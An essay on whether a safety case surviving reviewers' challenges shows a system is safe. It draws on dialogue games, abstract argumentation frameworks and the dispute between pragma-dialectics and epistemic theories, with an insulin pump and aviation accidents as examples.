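# Does surviving criticism show that a system is safe? Acceptance and truth in safety argument

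## Safety cases, challenges and the meaning of acceptance

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of reactors, oil platforms and military aircraft write them, and some regulators forbid a system to run until they have accepted its case. Reviewers decide largely by raising doubts, and they accept the case if its authors' answers hold up. Unlike safety, which is a property of the system, acceptance is the outcome of a discussion among particular people. People use the procedure because they expect the two to be connected. How closely they are connected matters to engineers, who have to sign documents on which lives depend, and to philosophers of argument, who disagree about whether the quality of an argument depends on truth at all.

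Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have recently written safety cases into their policies for advanced AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's online guidance asks for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid" (ASEMS, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024). Readers sometimes find an invalid argument compelling, so a case can meet the first requirement without meeting the third.

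### What goes into a case

The organisation with the legal duty to keep a plant safe owns its safety case, according to *Safety cases*, the guidance that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued to its inspectors in June 2026. It writes the case primarily for its own use, but in a form that independent reviewers and, where necessary, the regulator can examine. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, write that developers must build a safe system and supply true and compelling reasons for believing it safe, while assessors check that they have done so. Assessors may commission their own analyses but do not redo the developers' work, so they see the system mostly through the developers' account of it.

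A small medical device makes the parts of a case easier to see. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, use a portable insulin pump, which reads a blood-sugar sensor, computes how much insulin the patient needs and delivers it automatically. A hazard analysis, meaning a systematic search for ways the device could do harm, turns up eight hazards:

- an overdose of insulin
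- an underdose
- an exhausted battery
- electrical interference with other medical equipment
- parts breaking off in the body
- infection
- poor contact at the sensor or actuator
- an allergic reaction

The top claim of the case is that the pump is acceptably safe to operate. The makers support it with eight narrower claims, each that they have dealt with a particular hazard. They support the overdose claim with a more exact one, that the software will never compute a single dose above a fixed maximum. Evidence is what the makers can point to in support, such as 400 tests in which no dose went over the limit, or a mathematical proof that the program conforms to its specification. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the top claim.

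A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the evidence or argument offered supports it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, sort defeaters into three kinds, all of which can apply to the pump. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as a hospital log that records a dose above the maximum. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as the fact that the 400 tests ran on an older version of the software. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the step from evidence to claim. For example, if the testers tried only ordinary blood-sugar readings, 400 clean results show little about extreme ones.

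Goodenough and his co-authors also propose a way to record how many doubts about a claim have been eliminated. Their example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. They list six specific doubts about this claim and count four as eliminated. The remaining two are that the people in the user trials may have been atypical, and that the conditions of use may have been. They write the result as 4|6, read "four out of six", and warn that it is not a fraction and has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true. The warning would apply equally to six out of six, because the reviewers would have eliminated only the doubts that someone had thought to list.

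### Why review takes the form of a dialogue

People who want a system to be safe tend to notice the reasons for thinking it is, which is a problem if one person reviews a safety case alone with a checklist. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, regard vigorous sceptical debate as the best defence against this confirmation bias. They compare a defeater for an argument to a hazard for a system, since both are things to look for. Similarly, a clause of the Ministry of Defence's safety standard, which Yuan and Kelly quote, requires people to keep trying to refute the evidence and arguments throughout a system's life.

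In such a debate, a proponent defends the safety claim and a challenger questions or attacks it. The developers are usually the proponents and the assessors the challengers, though developers can also challenge their own work and would do well to. Yuan and Kelly suggest running the debate as a dialogue game, with rules for which moves each side may make and in what order. Each party has a "commitment store", a running record of what it has asserted or conceded, so that it can't drop an awkward admission later. *A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* (2014) presents a basic game of this kind for critical discussion, the rule-governed exchange that pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument, prescribes for resolving differences of opinion.

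The parties begin from starting points, propositions that both agree not to question, because they would never finish if they disputed everything. In Yuan and Kelly's account, the stakeholders first settle the goals, for example that the device must not harm people. For the pump, the parties might also take as given the maximum safe dose that clinicians have set. If the clinicians have set that dose too high, the discussion can finish without anyone challenging it.

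The proponent has the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply adequate reasons. A challenger only has to raise a relevant doubt that the maker cannot answer, and does not have to show that the pump is dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby make this explicit with the rule that once somebody attaches a defeater to a claim, the claim counts as unsupported until somebody refutes the defeater. Even proving an ordinary defeater correct normally shows only that the claim is unsupported. The claim may still be true, because the fault may lie in the argument rather than the pump.

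The method's software tool treats every step of an argument as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues sensibly chose this over a box for reviewers to tick, because a defeater records why a step is bad. They also expect developers to write a justification for every step and assessors to read it, so a step is supposed to go unchallenged only after someone has considered it. Still, the tool cannot distinguish a step that a reviewer examined and found good from one that the reviewer skimmed, and the proponent has to answer only the doubts that someone raises.

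### What "accepted" can mean

Regulators know that their approval has limits, and one of them has put it bluntly. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, written for inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, warns that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". It means that, in the inspectors' professional judgement, the document contains the required information and makes a reasoned case. Where the law requires an operator to "demonstrate" something, HSE takes the word to mean "show" and not "prove". Acceptance rests on the information in the document, plus any clarifications during assessment, and involves no verification. (New regulations, which HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)(Safety Case etc) Regulations 2015* (2015) explains, have since taken over for external waters.)

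Other people are less careful with the word. Someone who reports that "the safety case for the pump was accepted" might mean any of four things:

- The parties agree. The maker and the reviewers all endorse the claim, which they might do because they are tired, or because they have the same employer, without anyone having asked a hard question.
- The claim has survived the challenges raised. People did ask questions, and the maker met each of them by the rules of the discussion.
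- Belief in the claim is justified. The reasons or evidence are good enough to support believing it, though it may still be false.
- The claim is true. The pump is in fact as safe as the claim says, whatever anyone has argued.

Each of these can hold without the one below it. A claim can survive a review that raised only feeble challenges, and its survival then justifies very little. Excellent evidence can support a false claim if a thorough and sensible test campaign missed the one dangerous fault. A claim can also be true without being justified, as when a careless firm builds a safe pump by luck and has no good grounds for calling it safe. Bloomfield and Rushby treat justified belief as an approximation to truth, and fallible people have little else to work with, since they can check a claim against the facts only by gathering more evidence.

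The word "acceptance" is most useful if it means only the verdict that a claim has survived the challenges raised in a given discussion, so that people may act on it. A hospital might reasonably act on a claim without believing it, or the reverse. With this meaning, acceptance and truth can combine in four ways, illustrated here with invented examples.

| | The claim is true: the pump is safe | The claim is false: the pump is unsafe |
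|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Reviewers ask about overdose, battery and sensor; the maker answers well; the pump harms nobody. | Reviewers ask the same questions and hear the same answers; nobody asks about clock changes, and one night in autumn the pump repeats a dose. |
| **Rejected** | A reviewer finds that the tests ran on old software; the maker cannot repeat them in time, though the new software is fine. | A reviewer finds an overdose in the trial log; the maker cannot explain it, and the fault would have injured patients. |

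In the two accepted cases, the minutes of the meetings could match word for word. The reviewers know whether they accepted the case (the row), but they have to infer whether the pump is safe (the column). Rejection doesn't show that a pump is unsafe, either. The maker with the outdated tests failed to carry its burden of proof, and patients will wait longer for a pump that would have served them well. For most devices, the harm from such a delay is smaller and easier to put right than the harm from approving a device that kills.

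### Three difficulties

Few people are equipped to challenge safety arguments. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) observe in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that people review these arguments by hand and that the work requires expensive expertise. Kelly has complained that organisations with the skills to write a safety case too often lack the skills to criticise one, and ONR passes this complaint on to its inspectors. The consequences can be fatal, as in 2006, when the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, with all fourteen people on board, after leaking fuel caught fire. The safety case had listed fuel leaks as a hazard but classed them as "Improbable" based on past accident data. Maintenance staff thought that fuel couplings leaked far more often than the generic figures suggested, and operators at the aircraft's base did not know that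 the original safety case existed. The people best placed to question the case had too little part in its review. Yuan and Kelly think that a few standard questions about the data might have prevented the accident, which is plausible, though it is easier to pick out the right questions once an inquiry has reported.

More reviewers would not necessarily help if none of them raises the way the system could fail. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. Its designers had made the braking system engage only when both wheels were on the ground, because braking in the air is dangerous. A crosswind tilted the aircraft so that it touched down on one wheel, and the brakes did not work for about nine seconds. It ran off the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Yuan and Kelly trace the accident to an undiscovered hazard that led to an error in the specification.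 The software would have passed any test or proof that checked it only against that specification. A challenger can always ask, as they recommend, "How complete is the list of identified hazards?" The usual reply is that experienced engineers used a standard technique. That is some reason for confidence in the search, but nobody can learn from it what the search missed.

The remaining difficulty is learning from mistakes. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put this at no more than about one per billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot establish such a figure. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for the same number again without failing is only about 50 per cent. To show the required rate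 by testing, they would need around a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain how regulators certify aircraft anyway. Engineers start with prior confidence that the system has few or no critical faults. If that confidence is 95 per cent, a period of testing without failure makes it likely that the system will run for ten times as long without failure. When the aircraft enters service, the regulator needs assurance only for the first few months and the first few aircraft, and experience in service then supports each further step. By this reasoning, 10,000 hours of testing might be enough.

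The method relies on the safety case for its starting confidence and on being able to correct course later. After a crash, an airline can ground the fleet while engineers find the fault, but some failures would leave no such opportunity. Feakins and colleagues point out that if deploying an AI system carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity term in an ordinary risk assessment would appear to be infinite. They turn to the British principle that operators must reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, which lets an operator stop once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. It is hard to see how any effort could be disproportionate to an infinite loss. Somebody would still have to put a finite figure on the harm, or a firm limit on its probability, and get it right before the first failure.

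## What the verdict of a safety dialogue establishes

If a failure might be impossible to correct, people need to know exactly what they have learned when a safety case passes review. Theorists who have written rules for dialogues that test a case by argument and counterargument make the verdict depend on what the parties agreed beforehand and what they then said to each other. This is a more modest result than the truth, which some safety engineers hope to learn. *Six Honest Serving Men for Today (Dialectic Argumentation for Assurance Cases)* (Chinneck and Oakshott, 2021) glosses this kind of testing, called dialectic argumentation, as "investigation of truth".

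### The stages of a critical discussion

Pragma-dialectics, which Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in Amsterdam, divides a critical discussion into four stages. For the insulin pump they might go as follows:

- Confrontation: the maker claims that the software never computes a dose above the maximum, and a reviewer doubts it.
- Opening: the two decide who will defend the claim and who will question it, and they agree on starting points and rules.
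- Argumentation: the maker gives reasons, and the reviewer tests them.
- Conclusion: they settle whether the maker has defended the claim or must withdraw it.

Garssen and van Laar (2010) explain in *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges* that the parties have resolved their difference of opinion only if, after testing the claim against the challenger's doubts, they agree on whether it is acceptable "vis-à-vis this particular antagonist". The outcome also depends partly on the starting points, so a reviewer with different doubts, or the same reviewer with different starting points, could properly reach the opposite result about the same pump.

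Garssen and van Laar accept this consequence because people mostly argue when they have no agreed test for the truth. The philosophers John Biro and Harvey Siegel object that two people can then follow every rule and still agree on something unjustified. Garssen and van Laar do require, beyond agreement, that the parties' patterns of reasoning help them find errors. Otherwise the parties reach at most a "pseudo-resolution". Some settings also restrict the starting points, for example to legally obtained evidence. A regulator could likewise refuse to accept as a starting point any test result that nobody outside the maker's firm has checked.

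### A game with eleven moves

*A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* reduces the argumentation stage to a game small enough to check by hand, in which the maker defends one claim with one premise. Suppose the claim is again that the software never computes a dose above the maximum, and the premise is that the software conforms to its specification, which forbids such a dose.

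The reviewer can accept the premise at once, challenge it, or challenge the step from the premise to the claim. If the reviewer challenges the premise, the maker looks it up in the list of starting points. If the reviewer challenges the step, they apply a test of inference they chose in advance, such as the rules of propositional logic. If either check fails, the maker has to retract the premise and loses. No player may make exactly the same move twice, so a reviewer who has tried both challenges and received a good answer to each must accept, and the maker wins.

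Suppose the premise is false because somebody changed the program after engineers proved that it met the specification. If the parties put the premise on their list of starting points, the maker can beat any reviewer, because the look-up succeeds and the inference is sound. If they left it off the list, a reviewer who challenges the premise will win, but one who asks only about the inference, or who accepts straight away, will lose. The pump is the same in every case, and neither player ever has to examine it.

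The game is deliberately basic and leaves out much of what happens in a real review. The maker can offer only one argument. The reviewer can express doubt but can't contradict, so a reviewer holding a hospital log of an overdose could not present it. Prakken (2006) surveys richer systems that allow counterarguments in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, and his running example concerns safety. Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga concedes that it has an airbag but replies that newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul objects that newspapers are unreliable about technology. Olga then points out that the car has a very high maximum speed, and Paul withdraws his claim.

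If Olga had not thought of the car's speed, Paul could have kept his claim, even though the car would have been the same. He also did not have to give in, since he could have answered that he never drives fast.

Under Prakken's general definition, which covers any such exchange, the winner depends only on the sequence of moves, the topic, and the "context", meaning the knowledge that the parties presuppose throughout. Facts about the car can affect the result only if somebody has put them into the moves or the context. Prakken also assumes no connection between people's public commitments and their beliefs. His example is a defendant who knows he is guilty but argues that he is innocent. An engineer who privately suspects a fault could likewise defend the pump and win within the rules, although a decent safety culture ought to forbid it.

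### A tool for reviewing safety arguments

Yuan, Kelly and Xu (2015), in *Computer-assisted safety argument review*, brought dialogue games into safety engineering. They studied five established dialogue models and designed a new one for reviewing safety arguments. It supports persuasion, in which people try to settle a disagreement, and information-seeking, in which one person asks another for facts. Reviewers need both because they often have to find out what an argument means before they can decide whether to attack it. Yuan, Kelly and Xu then built a prototype for structured review dialogues and improved it in several rounds.

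A computer is useful here partly for keeping records. Yuan and Kelly had earlier wanted software to log the exchange and each side's commitments, so that the log could itself serve as evidence. After an accident, for example, an investigator could look up whether anybody had asked about fuel leaks and what answer they got.

Yuan, Kelly and Xu had people try the prototype and concluded that the approach appeared useful for safety review. But people may well like a tool that organises their questions even if they still ask the wrong ones. The finding doesn't give a detection rate, the probability that a review raises and upholds a fatal challenge when the system is unsafe. To estimate that rate, experimenters would have to give reviewers arguments with known flaws and count how many of the flaws they found with and without the tool. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged a year later that the framework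 cannot guarantee the quality of review arguments, which depends largely on the reviewers' strategic wisdom and expertise. They describe the aim of a review as "mutual acceptance" of the two parties' subjective positions, which is close to what Garssen and van Laar mean by resolution.

Their remedy was to have software look for flaws too. An engineer translates the statements of a safety argument into logical notation, and the software then searches for known bad patterns. One such pattern is the faulty analogy, which concludes that a new system is safe because it is like an old one that is safe. They mention this pattern as a possible cause of the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The software can detect that such an argument has no premise about the differences between the two systems. If the maker adds the premise that the differences are minor, the pattern is no longer objectionable.

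Somebody still has to find out whether the differences are actually minor. The same problem arises when a maker argues that a system is safe because each of its parts is safe. The software can prompt the maker to state that the parts do not interact dangerously, but the maker can state this whether or not it is true. These checks are still useful because people do leave such premises out, and a reviewer can more easily challenge a premise that is written down.

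### How one new argument can reverse the verdict

Real reviews involve many arguments that attack and defend one another, and it is not always obvious which of them are left standing. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to work this out that ignores what the arguments say. An argumentation framework, in his sense, is a set of arguments together with a list of which ones attack which. Mailly and Rossit (2020), in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation*, set out the definitions that matter here:

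- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
- A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, something in the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- An admissible set is complete if it contains every argument that it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete set, and gives the most cautious verdict.

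To find the grounded extension, one accepts every argument that nothing attacks, then every argument that the accepted ones defend, and so on until there is nothing to add. Suppose *b* attacks *a*, and *c* attacks *b*. Nothing attacks *c*, so *c* is accepted. It defends *a* by attacking *b*, the only attacker of *a*, so *a* is accepted too. The grounded extension is {*a*, *c*}. It is also the only complete set, because every complete set must contain *c* and therefore *a*.

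Then somebody raises a new argument *d*, which attacks *c* and which nothing attacks. Now *d* is accepted, and it defends *b* against *c*. The grounded extension becomes {*b*, *d*}, and *a* has fallen, although *d* does not attack it. Filled in with a dispute about the pump, the example looks like this:

| Argument | What it attacks | Before anyone raises *d* | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: The software never exceeds the maximum dose, because 400 tests found no excess. | – | Accepted | Rejected |
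| *b*: The testers used an older version of the software. | *a* | Rejected | Accepted |
| *c*: The dose calculation is the same in both versions. | *b* | Accepted | Rejected |
| *d*: The change log records an edit to the dose calculation after the tests. | *c* | Absent | Accepted |

The verdict changed when a reviewer read the change log, which had existed all along, and spoke up, but the software was no more or less safe than it had been the day before.

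The result holds for any framework and any accepted argument *a*. If we add a new argument *x* that attacks *a* and that nothing attacks, then every set defends *x*, because *x* has no attackers, and so every complete set contains *x*. A complete set is conflict-free, so none can contain *a* as well. However many earlier attacks *a* survived, it is, in this formal sense, as exposed to a new one as an argument that nobody has ever questioned.

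Extra defences help against indirect attacks. If the maker had also rerun the 400 tests on the new version, an argument based on those results would attack *b* too, and *a* would survive the discovery about the change log. This is one reason to want several independent lines of evidence for a safety claim. But extra defences against *b* would not protect *a* from an unanswered attack on *a* itself, such as a log of an actual overdose.

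Not every safety claim is in real danger of being overturned. Dung's arguments have no content, so a mathematician can always invent another. A reviewer has to find a good objection, and there may be none if the pump is safe and its evidence is sound. But the framework does not distinguish good objections from bad ones. If a reviewer misreads the change log and nobody corrects the mistake, *d* defeats *c* just as it would if the objection were correct. The formal verdict can accept a false claim or reject a true one, and a further argument can reverse it again.

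People can also choose how strict to be when arguments attack each other. Suppose one engineer argues that a drift in the pump's sensor is harmless, another argues that it is dangerous, and neither can answer the other. The three complete sets are the empty set, the set containing only the first argument, and the set containing only the second. Mailly and Rossit call an argument "credulously" accepted if it belongs to at least one of the permitted sets, and "skeptically" accepted if it belongs to all of them. Both engineers' arguments pass the credulous standard even though they contradict each other, so passing it is a poor basis for giving the pump to patients. Neither argument passes the sceptical standard. A regulator who reads that a claim is "acceptable" should find out which standard the analysts used.

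### Winning one exchange and having a winning strategy

A strong player can win at chess with a bad opening if the opponent misses the refutation. Logicians who use games to define validity face the same problem. In dialogical logic, which Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed, a proponent states a thesis and an opponent challenges it under fixed rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* describes the two as rivals with opposing goals during play. A player who can make no further move loses. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* defines the thesis as valid only if the proponent has a winning strategy, a way of playing that wins whatever the opponent does.

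A thesis suggested by the Warsaw accident illustrates the difference: "If the braking software meets its specification, then it meets its specification and the specification is right." The opponent attacks an if-then statement by asserting the "if" part and demanding that the proponent assert the "then" part. The opponent attacks an "and" statement by choosing one side and demanding that the proponent assert it. The opponent may attack each statement only once, and the proponent may assert a simple statement only if the opponent has already asserted it.

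The opponent begins by asserting that the software meets its specification. The proponent replies that the software meets its specification and the specification is right. If the opponent demands "the software meets its specification", the proponent wins by repeating the opponent's own assertion. If the opponent demands "the specification is right", the proponent has nothing to repeat and loses. The proponent can therefore win a legal game with this thesis even though it is not valid, but only if the opponent demands the first claim rather than the second. At Warsaw, the specification was in fact wrong.

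A safety review is closer to a single game than to a proof that a winning strategy exists. If a challenger could choose among ten questions at each of five turns, there would be 100,000 possible lines of questioning. Reviewers can follow more than one, because they can go back and try another objection, as Olga did with the car's speed. Good reviewers also choose their questions, and a few well-chosen ones may be worth more than thousands of others. Still, the maker has answered only the lines the reviewers tried. Unless somebody has analysed the whole game, the maker's answers to a different reviewer can only be inferred.

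Even a winning strategy would not always show that a system is safe. In the game with eleven moves, the maker had a winning strategy whenever the premise was a starting point and the inference was sound, but the premise could still be false. Beating every possible opponent then establishes only that the claim follows from the starting points. Dialogical logic can define validity by winning strategies because a logically valid thesis holds whatever the facts are, whereas the safety of a pump depends on the facts. People who design debates between AI systems face a related problem, since they want rules that give the winning strategy to the side telling the truth.

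### What the participants know between them

In all the dialogues so far, someone might have known of a fatal objection and kept quiet. Black and Hunter (2009), in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, designed a dialogue that rules this out for two cooperative participants. They had medicine in mind, where people often hold different pieces of the relevant knowledge and a wrong answer can do serious harm. They wanted the outcome to depend entirely on the rules, a fixed strategy and the participants' beliefs, so that nobody's skill in debate could influence it.

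Each participant is a software agent with its own beliefs, some about the state of the world and some that are rules. Every belief has a rank, which helps decide whether one argument defeats another. An agent might rank a belief from an established clinical guideline above one from a small trial. The agents build arguments together from these beliefs, then look for counterarguments, counterarguments to those, and so on, until they have a tree of every argument that could affect the verdict.

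Suppose a clinician's agent believes that the clock goes back one night in autumn while patients are wearing the pump. An engineer's agent believes that the pump repeats its schedule whenever the clock goes back, and that a repeated schedule gives a dangerous dose. Neither agent could use its own beliefs alone to construct the argument that the pump is unsafe that night. In Black and Hunter's system they will construct it together, because the strategy makes them share every belief that could be relevant.

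Black and Hunter prove that their dialogues are sound and complete relative to the result that a single agent would reach if it held all the beliefs of both participants. This improves on an earlier protocol by Amgoud and colleagues, which could end without finding an argument that the agents' combined beliefs supported. Black and Hunter note that the agents may be unable to pool their beliefs instead, because medical privacy may forbid it or there may be too many beliefs to send.

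This kind of completeness covers only what the participants already believe. Without the engineer's belief that the pump repeats its schedule, the two agents would follow the same procedure, find no argument about the clock and stop. Their dialogue would still be complete in Black and Hunter's sense. If both agents wrongly believed that the pump ignores clock changes, the verdict would reflect that mistake.

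Maintenance staff already held a belief that undermined the Nimrod's safety case, so an inquiry that included them could have brought it out. In the Warsaw case, if none of the A320's designers and reviewers had thought of a landing on one wheel, someone would have had to learn something new to raise the objection, because sharing what they already knew would not have produced it.

The guarantee also depends on cooperation. Black and Hunter's agents follow a strategy that makes them disclose relevant information, even when it defeats their own arguments. A manufacturer trying to sell a product has reasons to withhold such information, and Prakken's definitions allow a speaker to defend a claim without believing it. The verdict of an adversarial review may therefore not reflect everything the participants collectively know.

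### Possible, necessary and stable acceptance

Reviewers often know of objections that might be good but that nobody has checked. For instance, they may suspect that somebody edited the dose calculation but not have seen the change log. An incomplete argumentation framework lets them include such an objection as an argument and mark it as uncertain. A completion is an ordinary framework that contains all the certain arguments and some selection of the uncertain ones.

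Mailly and Rossit call an argument possibly accepted if it is accepted in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if it is accepted in all of them. In the dispute about the pump, suppose *d* is uncertain and *a*, *b* and *c* are certain. The claim *a* is then accepted in the completion that leaves out *d* and rejected in the one that includes it. So *a* is possibly but not necessarily accepted, and a careful reviewer would hold off on approval.

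A verdict is stable if no permitted addition can change it. The idea comes from work on structured arguments by Testerink, Odekerken and Bex, who had online trade fraud investigations in mind. An investigator can stop collecting facts once no further fact could change the conclusion. Mailly and Rossit applied the idea to Dung's frameworks and show that a verdict on an argument is stable exactly when the argument is either necessarily accepted or not possibly accepted. The pump's verdict is currently unstable. If the maker reruns the 400 tests on the current software and gets the same results, *a* will be accepted in both completions. The reviewers can then ignore the change log as an objection to these tests.

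The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) also describes a way to choose what to investigate. An uncertain argument is relevant if adding or removing it can help to bring about a stable verdict. Before the new tests, *d* is relevant, so somebody should read the change log. *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) covers uncertain attacks as well as uncertain arguments. For example, a reviewer may know that a hospital scanner produces a strong magnetic field without knowing whether the field disturbs the pump's sensor. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) extends relevance from single arguments to sets of arguments that somebody wants to defend together. Relevance is easier to compute for these sets.

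These methods would improve on a simple record of who won, because they show reviewers which open questions could change the decision and which they can safely leave open. The computation can be heavy, because each uncertain argument doubles the number of completions, and twenty yield more than a million. Deciding stability for the grounded extension is coNP-complete, which means in practice that a completion that overturns the verdict is easy to check once found, but no known method can quickly rule out all such completions in every case. Mailly and Rossit nevertheless point to existing software that can solve such problems efficiently.

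The other limitation is that the software can test the verdict only against objections somebody has already thought of, at least as possibilities. A faster computer would not remove this limitation, because Mailly and Rossit assume a fixed, finite "universe" of arguments, and every permitted addition comes from it. Designers of an aircraft's brakes might list a failed sensor, a burst tyre and a flooded runway as uncertain objections, compute all eight completions and correctly find that their claim is stable. If they had not thought of a crosswind that makes the aircraft land on one wheel, that finding would not cover it.

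They also cannot leave the universe open to any argument that anybody might raise. The new attacker *x*, which can overturn any accepted argument, would then always be allowed, so no accepted claim about any system would count as stable.

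## The dispute over whether good argument must answer to truth

People can follow every rule of a safety dialogue and still end up accepting a false claim. Philosophers disagree about whether this shows that anything was wrong with the argument. Since the early 1990s, John Biro and Harvey Siegel have objected that pragma-dialectics uses the wrong standard for good argument. Its defenders reply that nobody can apply the standard Biro and Siegel prefer. The answer affects what a regulator learns when told that the argument in a safety case is good.

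### Two standards for a good argument

Pragma-dialecticians judge an argument by its part in a discussion, and a discussion largely by its rules. A rule has problem validity if it helps the parties resolve their difference of opinion. Garssen and van Laar hold that this depends on how far the rule promotes criticism. A rule has conventional validity if the parties accept it. If the maker and the reviewer of an insulin pump agreed that nobody may ask about the battery, their rule would have conventional validity but not problem validity.

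Biro, Siegel and others hold an epistemic theory, on which an argument is good if it justifies belief in its conclusion. They see argument mainly as a way to get from what people already know, or justifiably believe, to something they do not. In *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma*, Siegel and Biro (2010) accept that requiring justification is a weaker demand than requiring truth.

Pragma-dialecticians follow Karl Popper's critical rationalism, so they don't aim to justify claims. Critical rationalists think that anyone who tries to justify every belief must give reasons for their reasons forever, argue in a circle, or stop at something they have not justified. The philosopher Hans Albert called this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who boasted of pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Critical rationalists conclude that people should look for mistakes instead of foundations.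 On this view, a safety claim is a conjecture that its maker may keep as long as it survives serious attempts to refute it.

This is a respectable defence of acceptance, and trying to refute claims also has a practical benefit. According to Garssen and van Laar, David Miller, another critical rationalist, argues that valid reasoning in support of a conclusion only repeats information already in the premises. Someone trying to refute a claim has to look for new information. A maker can restate the case that a pump is safe without gathering new data, but a reviewer trying to refute it has a reason to visit hospitals and read their dose logs.

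The trilemma itself is less convincing. Siegel and Biro answer it with the example of the 2010 World Cup final. Someone who watched the match, read about it afterwards and heard people discuss it is justified in believing that the Netherlands lost to Spain. That person need not give further reasons unless somebody produces evidence of, say, a hoax. The belief could still be wrong, but justification does not require certainty. Similarly, an engineer who has measured a pump's dose need not defend the measurement further unless somebody has a reason to doubt the instrument.

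### The handsome candidate

In Biro and Siegel's best-known example, from 1992, two people believe that the most handsome candidate should win an election and disagree only about which candidate that is. They discuss it, follow all the rules, and agree to vote for candidate C. Biro and Siegel call the result irrational because the shared belief is unjustified. The same thing can happen with a shared way of reasoning. Two gamblers may commit the gambler's fallacy by agreeing that black is due at roulette after a run of reds, then settle on a bet without breaking any of the rules of discussion.

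Garssen and van Laar accept that the voters' discussion was in order. They let the parties choose their starting points and would not rule out even an absurd one in advance, since handsomeness might turn out to be a sign of political strength. They think a premise should be assessed by people who study its subject, which for the pump's maximum dose would be clinicians. The parties may also discuss a starting point separately. Garssen and van Laar are stricter about the gamblers, whose way of reasoning would not help them find errors.

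They also ask who decides whether a disputed claim is a "known truth". Biro and Siegel have no list of such truths, and a theory of argument could not supply one. But people who disagree about a premise can often agree about what would be better or worse evidence for it. Two engineers who dispute a dose limit would presumably both trust a clinical trial more than a guess.

### What gives a criticism its force

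In their reply, Siegel and Biro argue that the amount of criticism cannot be what matters. Suppose somebody claims that Amsterdam is the most crowded city in Europe. One critic objects that it has the lowest population density of any European city, and another objects that it has many beautiful canals. Both are criticisms, but the first would be serious if it were true, while the second has no bearing on the claim.

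The objection about density has force because, if true, it is a good reason to believe that the claim is false. Siegel and Biro conclude that a criticism has force only if it positively supports a doubt. Pragma-dialecticians then face a dilemma. If they grade criticisms by how well reasons support them, they are using the epistemic standard after all. If they do not, they have changed the subject and cannot say why surviving a criticism counts in a claim's favour.

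Siegel and Biro make the same point about Garssen and van Laar's description of argument as "coping with criticism". If coping means only keeping to the rules, both parties can cope without either changing their mind. If it means that one party gives in, then coping is a matter of persuasion, and the wrong party may have given in. Coping bears on the quality of the argument only if it means that the better-supported side prevails.

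Pragma-dialecticians have a partial answer. They attach critical questions to each pattern of reasoning, so they can dismiss some objections as irrelevant without deciding what is true. For example, they can dismiss a complaint about the colour of a pump's case because it has no bearing on the dose. But when a reviewer asks whether the tests ran on the current software and the maker says yes, someone has to judge whether the maker has good grounds for the answer. Siegel and Biro seem right that this is a judgement about evidence, but that does not show that discussion is a poor way to reach it.

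### Hamblin and Johnson

Some logicians preferred acceptance to truth before pragma-dialectics existed. In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian logician Charles Hamblin proposed that the listener must accept a good argument's premises and the kind of step that leads from them to the conclusion. His criteria do not mention truth. Botting (2012), in *Pragma-Dialectics Epistemologized*, quotes Hamblin's view of the logician as "at best, a trained advocate", with no authority to rule on whether a statement is true. A logician who declares a premise true becomes a participant in the argument, and the other participants can disagree.

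Ralph Johnson, a Canadian logician, answered in *Acceptance Is Not Enough* (1990) that premises must be true as well as acceptable, partly because people who argue already treat truth as a requirement. Saying that a premise is false is among the most serious objections to an argument. If acceptance were all that mattered, that objection would be irrelevant whenever the listener had accepted the premise. Engineers talk as Johnson would expect. If they learn that the pump's tests ran on old software, they say that they were wrong to accept the results, not merely that they have stopped accepting them.

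Hamblin is right that reviewers can learn the truth only through evidence and argument. But Johnson's point still holds, because people can aim at something they can't check directly.

### Whether consensus leads to truth

Christoph Lumer, who also defends an epistemic theory, attacks the goal of pragma-dialectics in *The Epistemic Inferiority of Pragma-Dialectics* (2012). He calls this goal "unqualified consensus", meaning agreement with no condition on how good its grounds are. People may want agreement in order to end a quarrel, but agreement on good grounds would do that too and leave them with more true beliefs. Lumer compares pragma-dialectics to heating a room with candles, which might work but is no reason to reject a modern heater.

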